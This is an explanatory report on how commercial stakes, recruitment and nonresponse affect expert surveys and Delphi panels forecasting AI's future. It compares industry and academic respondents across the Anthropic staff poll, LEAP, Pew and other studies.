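# Industry participants in expert elicitations about the future of AI

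## Expert elicitation, commercial stakes and the meaning of capture

Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements, often as probabilities, on questions where data are lacking. Governments use it when they must make decisions before the evidence arrives. Many questions about the future of artificial intelligence are of this kind because they concern systems that nobody has built yet. But many of the people who know the technology best work for, own shares in or take money from the companies whose prospects they are judging.

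In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, polled 1,334 of its own employees, and the polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. When the researchers ran the answers through Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030 and the median adult's implied 5.4%, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

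A finance ministry that believed the staff's forecasts would write a very different budget from one that believed the public's. Officials are among the intended readers, since Anthropic's economists write on the company's *Economics* page that they publish and fund research to help policymakers prepare. But employees with shares gain if investors come to expect what the staff expect. Less than four weeks after the study came out, the company opened the roadshow for its share sale, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 10 November. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, though it later fell towards $1 trillion.

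None of that shows the 91% figure is wrong. The researchers polled the staff because these employees build and use the most capable models every day. How much weight an official should give the figure depends on why the staff answered as they did, which a single survey cannot establish.

### How organisers collect expert judgement

In a one-off survey, experts fill in a questionnaire alone. The organisers average the answers, usually weighting each person equally, and publish the spread to show how much the experts disagree. The method works with many experts and many questions, and respondents cannot sway one another. Some organisers survey the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

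In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they may revise their own. The result is a group estimate, ideally one on which the experts have converged, often accompanied by their reasons. Anonymity should keep a dominant personality from swaying the others, but it can also hide from participants who the others work for, so they cannot discount an argument because of the employer of the person making it.

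Experts do not always revise their scores after a discussion, even when their views have changed. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe a project at the OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy, in which computer scientists rated whether AI could answer questions from tests written for humans. After a first round of ratings, the team held a three-hour online meeting and invited the experts to change their scores. Nobody did, although several had explained in the meeting how their views had changed. The team dropped the option to revise and supplemented the scores with an account of the discussion, so part of the result depended on how the organisers interpreted it.

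An advisory workshop relies on conversation from the start. Invited experts and interested parties meet to score options, write scenarios or draft advice for a public body, and they usually produce a ranking or a text. Baret and colleagues recommend discussion for small, mixed groups that face complicated questions and need to agree on what the question means. They also warn that a badly run discussion can end in groupthink or overconfidence. A company's employee can persuade the other fourteen people in a workshop of fifteen, whereas in a survey of a thousand people the same employee's answer makes up only a thousandth of the average.

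### Commercial stakes, on both sides

A commercial stake is a financial interest in the answer to a question. The most obvious kind is a salary from a company in the industry being judged, and a panel member who earns one is an industry participant. Shares tie a person's wealth more directly to what others believe about the company's future.

Consultancy and advisory posts are harder to see from a job title. Anton Korinek, a co-author of the Anthropic survey, is a professor at the University of Virginia who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, as Park notes. A survey that sorted people by main employer would classify him as an academic. Job titles also don't show research grants or access to models, data and computing power that many university researchers cannot afford. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked the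 affiliations on 58,687 papers in natural language processing. They found at least one industry author on 27.65% of them, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers came from industry authors alone, so most industry involvement was through collaboration, which makes it hard to separate company experts from independent ones.

People can also benefit from judgments against an industry. An employee of a rival company gains if a panel judges a competitor's product unsafe. Lawyers pay expert witnesses to testify against companies, and campaign groups raise money by warning of danger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An organization like Guidelight has more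 work when people take the risk more seriously. Adler may still be right, and he may have co-founded Guidelight because he already held that view. Anyone who discounts the views of Anthropic staff because they own shares should also ask what their critics stand to gain.

### Conflict, effect, bias and capture

People often use four terms here as if they were one. They are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

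Under the definition that Bosten and Kleinberg adopt, a person has a conflict of interest when she must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable, even if she never acts on that interest. Strictly, an Anthropic employee who answers an internal poll has a stake but no conflict, because she is not judging on anyone else's behalf. She would have a conflict if a government asked for her judgement as an expert.

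An affiliation effect is a measured difference in answers between experts with different kinds of employer, whatever its cause. A conflict of interest need not produce one. The Anthropic staff whose views on 2030 were so far from the public's held much the same view as the public of what AI can do today. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that even people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

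The comparison group for the 52-point gap over the Nobel-level discovery were not experts, so the gap is not an affiliation effect in this sense. In 2025 Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, discussed with Wiblin surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than US adults. Some of Anthropic's gap probably reflects expertise that a university researcher would share. Isolating the employer's effect would require comparing the staff with experts elsewhere.

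Bias is error in one direction, so establishing it requires knowing the true answer. If AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the staff were right and the sceptical majority of the public was wrong. An affiliation effect shows only that the two groups cannot both be right, and both may be wrong.

Capture is a lasting shift in a panel's output towards an industry's interest, caused by the industry's influence rather than by better evidence. A panel can have biased members without being captured. If four people on a panel of twenty each overstate a probability by 20 percentage points, the panel's mean rises by four points, but its median may not change. Other members' errors in the opposite direction may also cancel out the overstatement.

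Capture can also occur without any expert changing an answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process it calls industrial selection. A company picks from a varied pool of scientists, funding those whose views already suit it and leaving them to work independently. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and become the obvious people to invite onto panels. The field's apparent opinion shifts, even though every one of them may be honest. Showing that this has affected a panel requires knowing roughly what the panel would have concluded without the company's money, which is much harder to establish than who paid whom.

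### Why answers might differ by employer

An affiliation effect has four possible explanations, and an official would respond to each one differently.

Industry participants may simply have better information. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 59% of staff said AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Few people elsewhere have seen work organised in this way. Staff and the public drew nearly the same link between AI doing more of their own job and higher unemployment, so they seem to disagree about what AI will be able to do rather than how labour markets behave. That is consistent with staff being better informed, but equally consistent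 with staff overrating the technology for some other reason. Where better information explains the difference, an official should give the industry's answers more weight.

Self-selection shapes opinion within a company before anyone draws a salary. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People who joined for that reason expected powerful AI before they had any shares. Departures also affect which views remain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, so any later staff poll would omit his dissenting view. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and it is uncertain how widely they share the convictions of the early staff. If selection explains the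 gap, knowing where people work indicates what they believed when they joined but gives little evidence of whether they were right.

Motivated belief is a sincere conviction that happens to suit the person who holds it. It could bias estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research, which matter a great deal to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence comes from researchers at frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. In a 2025 randomised trial that they cite, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The trial shows that people can honestly misjudge AI's effect on their work, but it did not vary the developers' financial interests, so it does not show whether motivated belief affects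 company staff. AI tools have also improved a great deal since the trial.

Deliberate misreporting means giving an answer one does not believe, or holding back what one knows. Surveys can hardly detect it, and the documented cases involve the publication of research. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company fired her over a paper on the problems of large language models; Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that she had refused to retract it. Employees who remember such cases have a reason to be careful on a panel, even an anonymous one. The direction of the resulting error depends on the audience, since a company may want investors to expect rapid progress and regulators to expect little danger.

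### Should industry experts take part?

The best reason to invite industry participants is that they have seen results nobody else has. Sarma and colleagues write that the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies. A panel without company staff would have to rely on what the companies chose to publish. Someone who runs hundreds of agents a week also knows where the agents fail, and little of that knowledge reaches journals. A commercial stake can be a source of information as well as bias. The RAND researchers treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong.

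The main objection is that industry participants may be unable to share what they know. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that extensive non-disclosure agreements generally bind technology companies' scientists, who need approval before they publish. Such a participant can offer a probability but not the evidence behind it, so the rest of the panel must take it on trust. Sometimes the evidence does not exist. Four Meta employees have alleged that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children who use its virtual-reality headsets; Meta has said that any deletions of data were to protect minors' privacy. Companies can also withhold what they know. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Exxon, whose scientists made remarkably accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s that the company chose not to disclose.

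A panel may need a company's data without needing its staff. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies could share internal figures with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. They also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That rule concerns who runs the exercise, so company staff could still answer questions in it. The case for including them is strongest when they can show the panel evidence rather than only add another estimate.

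### Where influence can enter

Influence can enter an elicitation at five stages: recruitment, questions, answers, aggregation and use. Recruitment begins with the sampling frame, the list of people from which organisers choose whom to invite. For one OECD exercise, Baret and colleagues contacted about 170 experts, 119 of them recommended by the small group already working with the project. No company was involved in that, but the example shows how much the first few people chosen can affect who else is invited.

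Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition of advanced AI can shift estimates of its arrival by ten to fifteen years. Whoever drafts the questions may also set the threshold at which a panel counts as agreeing, and tobacco companies gained this power when they funded Delphi studies. The four explanations above apply when participants answer the questions.

Aggregation, the combining of many answers into one figure, involves choices that look minor but can change the result. In the Anthropic study, the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded these answers from each question's results. If they had instead counted them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the share of the public expecting one would have fallen from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had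 no "don't know" option. The study reported the two groups separately, a practice known as subgroup reporting. Pooling them would have given a figure of about 45%, and readers could not have known that one respondent in nine worked for Anthropic.

The last stage is use, when officials and journalists decide which figure to repeat and which conditions to drop. The researchers wrote that the staff's answers were not the company's plans or official forecasts. A briefing note that quoted growth of 17.1% without that caveat would present an internal poll as the company's prediction.

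## How experts are recruited and who declines

To recruit experts, organisers draw up a list of candidates (a sampling frame), decide who on it is eligible, send invitations, and track who accepts and who finishes. People drop out at every step, usually in large numbers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) contacted 4,866 experts. Ninety economists, 30 AI industry professionals and 27 AI policy professionals completed the survey. The researchers then removed people who did not meet their criteria, leaving 69, 27 and 25 respectively, so their expert results come from about one in forty of the people they contacted.

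A response rate of one in 40 does little harm if the 39 experts who didn't answer have similar views to the one who did. A commercial stake is one reason their views might differ, and it can affect whom the organisers invite as well as which experts agree to take part.

### Who is on the list

Many AI surveys recruit people who have published at machine-learning conferences, because the proceedings are public and often include email addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers this way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, drew on people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and similar conferences in 2022.

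A list of experts drawn from conferences looks academic but includes many people with company posts. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 82.8% of respondents gave an academic affiliation and 22.7% an industry one. They could tick both, and at least 5.5% must have, since the shares add up to 105.5%. Company involvement also varies by venue. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 35% of papers at EMNLP, a top natural language processing conference, and on 18% of workshop papers. An organiser who samples only top venues therefore gets a list with far more company involvement, perhaps without noticing.

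Conference lists also leave out company researchers whose employers don't let them publish, so an engineer who runs a company's largest training jobs may never appear on one.

For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, researchers drew on a wider pool, listing all 8,377 people who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS and a conference on fairness and accountability, as well as the AI & Big Data Expo and the AI in Finance Summit New York. Trade show speakers are more likely to have something to sell than people who publish papers on fairness, so the choice of events strongly influences the mix of stakes among the experts.

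To recruit from industry, Karger and colleagues sent 454 invitations to staff at the leading companies in a ranking of computing power used for training and in a public leaderboard of model performance. They sent another 1,755 to staff at private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. This method reaches people whom conference lists miss, but it covers only companies that have already ranked highly or raised a lot of money. It would probably miss people whose start-ups failed because the technology did less than the founders had hoped, and they might well give lower forecasts.

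The same team's list of economists shows how hard it is to keep groups apart. Their criteria allowed economists with doctorates who work at frontier AI companies to count as economists. They drew partly on a pool of 481 speakers and participants at events on the economics of AI, whose organisers included think tanks, Federal Reserve banks and OpenAI. OpenAI's choice of guests therefore slightly influenced which economists the team would approach for a study of AI's economic effects.

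Other organisers start with people they know. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of forecasts about conscious AI, recruited through research groups, policy organisations and professional contacts. Two of its 67 participants worked in industry. The researchers behind *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) approached attendees of an AI safety conference and people in their own networks, and they acknowledge that industry researchers were underrepresented relative to their influence. Academics and non-profit staff who recruit through their contacts mostly reach people in similar jobs, and organisers at an AI company who did the same would mostly reach people in industry.

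In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) deliberately sought the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, including key technical staff at frontier AI companies. This is a sensible way to find out what advice officials are likely to hear, but any industrial selection of the kind that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe will carry over into the panel, however careful the organisers are afterwards.

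### Who is eligible

Eligibility rules usually test expertise, but they can also exclude people with a stake in the subject. For example, a rule that rewards publishing favours people whose job is to publish. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, chose 303 experts for their influential publications, leadership in professional bodies and conference appearances. Of these, 94.4% had relevant publications and 17.2% worked in industry.

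Karger and colleagues required most of their economists to have a doctorate and either 300 citations or a post at a highly ranked institution. They made the final exclusions after collecting the answers, with the help of an AI agent that searched public information about each person. This removed 21 of the 90 economists but only three of the 30 industry professionals, who qualified by their job alone. Excluding people after they have answered would be risky if an interested party did it, because that party could see which answers it was discarding. The main protection is to have written criteria, as this team did.

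The clearest case of an eligibility rule that selects experts by their attitudes comes from tobacco research. *International Expert Consensus on Relevant Health and Functioning Concepts* (Law, Afolalu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study for Philip Morris, whose research division employed some of the team. The company was developing a questionnaire for people who switch from cigarettes to smoke-free products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, and it wanted experts to rank the health effects worth measuring. A recruitment firm contacted about 3,100 experts and kept 105, from 26 countries.

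The firm expected some health professionals to object to a tobacco sponsor, so it first surveyed them on which industries they would consider working with on health topics, listing tobacco companies alongside mining, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. It followed up only with those who named tobacco without prompting. A separate rule allowed up to half of the panel to have worked for or advised the tobacco industry.

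A filter like this changes a panel's opinion even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 1,000 experts are evenly split over whether switching to smoke-free products improves health, and 20% of those who think it does would work on a tobacco company's study, compared with 5% of those who doubt it. The panel would have 100 believers and 25 doubters, a majority of four to one. In a Delphi study, the effect may grow because the doubters learn between rounds that they are a small minority.

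It is hard to judge how far this affected the real study. The experts mostly ranked symptoms, and a doctor hostile to the industry might also have put cardiovascular symptoms, shortness of breath and chest pain at the top. The screen matters more for a question in the last round about how likely each item was to change when a smoker switched. Of 101 experts, 74 thought gum problems were likely or extremely likely to change. A few experts doubted that cardiovascular symptoms would change, and some of them said that both kinds of product contain the same active ingredients. That view was probably more common among the experts whom the screen had turned away.

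Law and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias and say that people who did not take part might have different views. They do not say in the text how many of the roughly 3,000 non-participants failed the screen, ignored the email or failed some other test, so readers cannot estimate the size of the bias. An AI company that recruited panellists only from academics willing to take its money would be applying the same filter.

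### Who accepts and who finishes

The wording of an invitation affects who finds it interesting. Grace and colleagues gave few hints about the content of their survey. The emails for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* said only that the survey concerned AI, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no more reason to open them than anyone else. Neutral emails can draw a low response, and 6.2% of the people who received these took part.

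Pew Research Center ran a trial in August 2024 that produced very few completed interviews. The researchers then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to stress the importance of the topic, and added a $25 gift card after testing it on 400 people. Of the 7,933 people they emailed, 1,013 (12.8%) responded. Waiting for the start of term helps recruit professors but not company staff, and an email that stresses a topic's importance appeals most to people who already care about it.

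Payment also affects who takes part. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours and offered ten $500 prizes for the best written reasoning. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than the full list of economists. Of those who took part, 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the list, and only two of the 69 belonged to the group of well-known economists. A fee that appeals to a junior researcher may matter little to a Nobel laureate or, perhaps, to a senior engineer with shares in an AI company.

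Experts also consider who is running a survey when deciding whether to answer. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, industry made up 17.2% of the people invited but only 7.9% of those who answered. That is about six replies from 52 industry experts, or 12%, compared with 28% from everyone else. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Company staff may have expected their answers to be read with hostility, or may have been less interested in a survey about regulating their employers. The researchers suggest that the results could lean towards cautionary views and miss practical knowledge of whether safety measures can work, but they are not confident in any one explanation because the sample is small.

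Some people drop out after accepting. Of the 4,102 who began the survey for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, 1,717 did not finish, and only 153 of those got beyond the fifth question. Including the unfinished answers moved no result by more than 3%, which suggests that dropout had little effect on results for the questions these people did answer. LEAP asks its panel for forecasts every month. Its *Wave 2* (2025) drew answers from 57 of the 76 industry members (75%) and about 84% of the other experts. The gap in one wave could be chance, but if it lasted, the industry share of the panel would shrink a little each time.

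| Survey | Frame | Approached | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Conference authors | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Conference authors | about 9,400 | 582 | 6.2% |
| Pew Research Center | Speakers and authors at 21 conferences | 7,933 | 1,013 | 12.8% |
| Uuk and colleagues | Selected experts and contacts | 303 | 76 | 25% |
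| Karger and colleagues | Economists, company staff and think tanks | 4,866 | 147 | 3.0% |
| Law and colleagues | A recruitment firm's contacts | about 3,100 | 105 | 3.4% |

The shares are not a ranking of quality, because Karger and colleagues asked for a full day's work and the tobacco figure includes people the organisers turned away.

### What unequal response does to the result

If 300 of the 1,000 people in a sampling frame work in industry, and they respond at 2% while everyone else responds at 4%, the organiser receives six industry replies and 28 others. Industry's share falls from 30% of the frame to about 18% of respondents. Response rates can differ this much. Karger and colleagues received 30 completed surveys from about 2,200 industry invitations (1.4%) and 27 from 594 invitations to policy researchers (4.5%). Both rates would be slightly higher without the people who appeared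 on more than one list.

Whether this distorts the answer depends on how opinion and response are related, and a standard formula gives the size of the error. Give each person in the frame an answer *y* and a probability *p* of responding. People with a high *p* turn up more often, so the expected average among respondents is roughly the sum of *p* × *y* over the whole frame, divided by the sum of *p*. Subtracting the true average of the frame leaves

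bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / *p̄*

where *p̄* is the mean response rate and Cov(*p*, *y*) is the covariance, the average of *p* × *y* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when people with higher answers are likelier to respond, and zero when opinion and response are unrelated.

Suppose the 300 industry staff give an event a 60% chance on average and the other 700 people in the sampling frame give it 40%, so the average for the whole frame is 46%. If 2% of the industry staff and 4% of the others respond, the mean response rate is 3.4% and the covariance between response rate and forecast is −0.084. The bias is then −0.084 / 0.034, or about −2.5 points, so the survey average is about 43.5%.

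Because the bias is the covariance divided by the mean response rate, the same gap between groups causes more bias when few people respond. If the same two groups responded at 52% and 54%, the gap would still be two points and the covariance would still be −0.084, but the bias would fall to less than 0.2 of a point. When few people respond, a gap that small can make one group twice as likely to appear as the other. A low response rate does not bias the result if opinion is unrelated to who answers. The direction of the bias depends on who stays away. In this example the survey understates the industry's view, whereas the tobacco screen gave too much weight to the views of people at ease with the sponsor.

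### Correcting for those who stayed away

Organisers who know something about the people who did not answer can give more weight to respondents who resemble those people. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is the fullest example of this method. The researchers knew the field, yearly publications and citations, career length and any earlier engagement with AI of everyone they contacted. Within each field, they estimated how likely each type of person was to respond, and gave larger weights to respondents of the types that rarely did.

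Karger and colleagues weighted only their economists, by experience and continent. Europeans made up 60% of the economists who took part but 41% of the sampling frame. After weighting, the most heavily weighted economist counted about 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted. The median forecast of annual growth around 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, so the absence of those who did not take part affected at least one headline figure. The other groups, including the industry professionals, whose response was weakest, were too small to weight. The researchers say that results for these groups describe the people recruited rather than their wider populations. The characteristics the team compared for economists did not include shares or consultancy fees, which are hard to find in public records.

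Pew Research Center did not weight its experts because no reliable figures exist for the population of AI experts. Without such figures, nobody can say what share of a representative panel should come from companies.

Weighting by employer may not solve the problem, because the people who respond may differ from their colleagues who don't. Suppose, in the earlier example, that half of the industry staff put the event at 80% and half at 40%, and that 3% of the optimists respond but only 1% of the sceptics. Industry's response rate is still 2% and its true average is still 60%, but its respondents average 70%. Weighting industry back up to 30% of the sample gives 49%, three points too high. The unweighted survey would have given 45.3%, which is closer to the true 46% only because the shortage of industry respondents offset their excess optimism. An organiser who sees only the replies cannot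 tell that optimists were more likely to respond.

### Company rules

Some industry experts may want to answer but be unable to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe non-disclosure agreements and approval requirements that restrict what technology companies' scientists publish. There is also some evidence of concern about agreements that stop staff from criticising an employer. Uuk and colleagues asked their panel about whistleblower protections, defined to include avoiding such agreements. Between 66% and 75% agreed that these protections would be effective, depending on the type of risk. These figures do not measure how many people have signed such agreements.

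It is unclear whether these rules apply to an anonymous questionnaire. Selecting a probability discloses very little, but many surveys ask for more. LEAP's experts write an average of 92 words to explain each forecast, and a cautious employee may decline to do that even if no rule forbids it.

Response figures don't show why people didn't take part, because an unanswered email looks the same whether its recipient was forbidden to reply, too busy or no longer at that address. Organisers could ask people who decline whether they were free to take part, and publish the answers by type of employer. Companies could state whether staff need permission to answer outside surveys. This information would help officials interpret the results for an industry subgroup. If some companies forbid participation and others allow it, the subgroup represents only the companies that allow it, and inviting more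 people from the others will not change that.

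## AI surveys compared by respondents' employers

A few surveys of AI experts include enough company staff to compare their answers with those of other respondents. In one of them, the monthly LEAP panel, company staff make much the same forecasts as academics and policy researchers. The gaps are wider on questions about the economy decades from now or about whether AI will do good, and the widest is between one company's employees and the general public. Surveys define "industry" differently, and how much can be inferred from a gap depends on the definition.

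### Forecasts from LEAP

Murphy and colleagues launched LEAP in June 2025 and plan to run it for at least three years. Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 AI policy researchers. The team also surveyed 60 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts once the outcomes are known, so panellists who bias their answers to suit an employer slightly reduce their expected earnings.

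Panellists counted as industry if their main affiliation at enrolment was a company, even if the team had found them through academic publications. Of the 76, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other companies near the top of rankings by computing power or fundraising, or had helped build leading language models. The remaining 35 joined through other routes, such as referrals and lists of widely cited computer scientists. Staff of the five leading companies make up about a quarter of the industry group and 6% of the experts. The group average combines people with different financial interests, since an engineer at a small firm that buys access to other companies' models gains when those models get cheaper, which an OpenAI shareholder would not want.

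The median citation count is 9,100 among the 59% of industry members for whom counts are available, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. The comparison between the two groups is therefore partly between researchers in different jobs.

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four expert groups on all 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, six for each forecast, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about 20. The team concludes that the groups do not differ discernibly and questions the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress.

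The 32 significant differences still exceed the 20 expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, an excess that large would occur only about 1% of the time. But they are far from independent, because the same people answered every question and many of the forecasts are low, middle and high estimates of a single quantity. One unusual group of respondents can therefore produce many significant results. Half of the comparisons also don't involve industry (some compare economists with computer scientists, for example), and the total doesn't show how many of the 32 involve company staff. The team acknowledges that the groups are small enough that the tests would miss modest differences.

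The superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts, nearly always by expecting less progress. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. Some of the contrast with the employer comparisons arises because tests on the pooled experts can detect smaller differences. Even so, the clearer divide seems to be between people who work on AI in any capacity and people recruited for their forecasting record. Professors and think-tank researchers who study AI also gain when others take the subject seriously, so a shared interest could raise the whole panel's forecasts without creating any difference between employers, as could shared knowledge.

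The policy researchers are not a neutral comparison group either. Most work at organisations such as RAND, Brookings, Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute. By a deliberately broad definition, 28% of all the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the same movement. If company staff and policy researchers expect similar things, some of them may have formed those expectations through effective altruism, and comparing the two groups would then understate any effect of working for a company.

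The clearest evidence against a general industry bias is that the panel's company staff seem to expect slower progress than the people who run the companies. Leaders of frontier AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert in the first wave gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario for 2030, the one closest to those predictions, and a 28% chance to progress levelling off near the current state. Since the expert groups gave similar answers, the industry members' forecasts appear to have been closer to the economists' than to those of their own chief executives. Chief executives hold far more shares and speak to investors in public, but they also see more internal results, and either could explain the difference.

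Murphy and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of frontier company staff affected the results. Staff of ten leading AI developers made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Weighting raised their share to 16% and left the headline results unchanged. This is less reassuring than it looks, because even if those staff had answered 20 points higher than everyone else on some question, doubling their share would have moved the panel's mean by only 1.6 points, and the median perhaps not at all.

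### Economists and AI experts on growth

The survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, is the usual evidence that AI experts and economists see the future differently. The researchers asked respondents what they expected of the US economy, and then what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

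Economists and AI experts gave similar forecasts when the question set no conditions. The median respondent in both groups forecast annual economic growth of 2.5% for the years to 2030. For the years around 2050, the median economist forecast 2.5% and the median AI expert 3.0%. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, economists forecast 3.3% for 2030 and AI experts 3.7%. For 2050, they forecast 3.5% and 5.3%, rates at which an economy doubles in about 20 and 13 years respectively.

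The gap at 2050 is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two medians overlap. The economists' interval runs from 3.0% to 4.0% and the AI experts' from 3.5% to 7.0%. The AI experts also disagreed far more among themselves. The middle half of their answers ranged from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists. Across the survey, Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

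"AI experts" here means 27 company employees and 25 policy researchers, and the forecast tables combine the two groups. A combined median of 5.3% could result from company staff typically saying 7% and policy researchers 4%, or the reverse. The written reasons hint at one difference, since policy researchers mentioned the danger of an AI investment bubble more often than any other group. Company staff may have worried less about a bubble because they knew more about demand for their products, or because it is uncomfortable to believe that about one's employer.

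The AI experts' forecasts would be an odd way to promote the industry. For 2050, under rapid AI progress, they forecast 8% unemployment, compared with the economists' 6%. They expected workers to receive 40% of national income and median household income to be $95,000, while the economists expected 45% and $100,000. Predicting that AI will replace workers advertises its value to employers, but it is a poor message for voters and regulators. Overall, the answers suggest that the experts believe AI will be powerful more than they believe it will be good for people.

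LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the same survey in February and early March 2026. Those results list computer scientists separately, which allows a better test of whether the gap comes from where respondents work. The expert groups were 54 economists, 51 computer scientists, and 126 company and policy staff, who were again combined into one group.

| Median forecast, LEAP, early 2026 | Economists | Company and policy staff | Computer scientists | Superforecasters |
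|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Annual growth to 2030, if rapid | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth around 2050, if rapid | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, if rapid | 55% | 52% | 50% | 55.8% |

The gap between economists and the combined group reappeared, at 4.0% against 6.0% for 2050. But the computer scientists, more than half of whom were professors when the panel began, gave 5.5%. For 2030 they expected faster growth than the company and policy staff did, and the largest fall in the share of adults who work, even though they thought rapid progress less likely than either of the other expert groups did. On these questions, a person's discipline seems to predict their answer better than whether they work for an AI company.

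The economists' written reasons support that reading. They most often said their forecasts were modest because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement about the economic effects of AI progress, rather than about the progress itself. Economists, unlike AI engineers, are trained to analyse such effects.

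University computer scientists also have commercial stakes, since many of their papers have company co-authors, so this comparison does not cleanly separate people with a stake from people without one. It still shows that an official who sees AI experts forecasting 5.3% and economists 3.5% should not attribute the difference to company salaries.

### Judgements about whether AI will do good

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 conference authors, the median respondents from industry and academia both put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5%. Industry respondents put slightly more weight on good outcomes. The identical medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because people answer such questions in round numbers. Two groups can share a median of 5% even if one has many more members at 1% and the other many more at 20%.

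In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts, published in 2025, 63% of those who worked at companies expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 55% of those at universities. Even if the whole sample had been split evenly between the two groups, the sampling error on the difference would have been about six points either way, so the eight-point gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

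Nobody can check this affiliation effect because, as Murphy and colleagues observe, Pew asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next 20 years without defining a measurable outcome. Two experts who expect the same events may disagree about whether those events are good, since one may care most about medical progress and the other about jobs. Self-selection could also produce a gap this large, since people who think AI will do harm have a reason not to work for an AI company.

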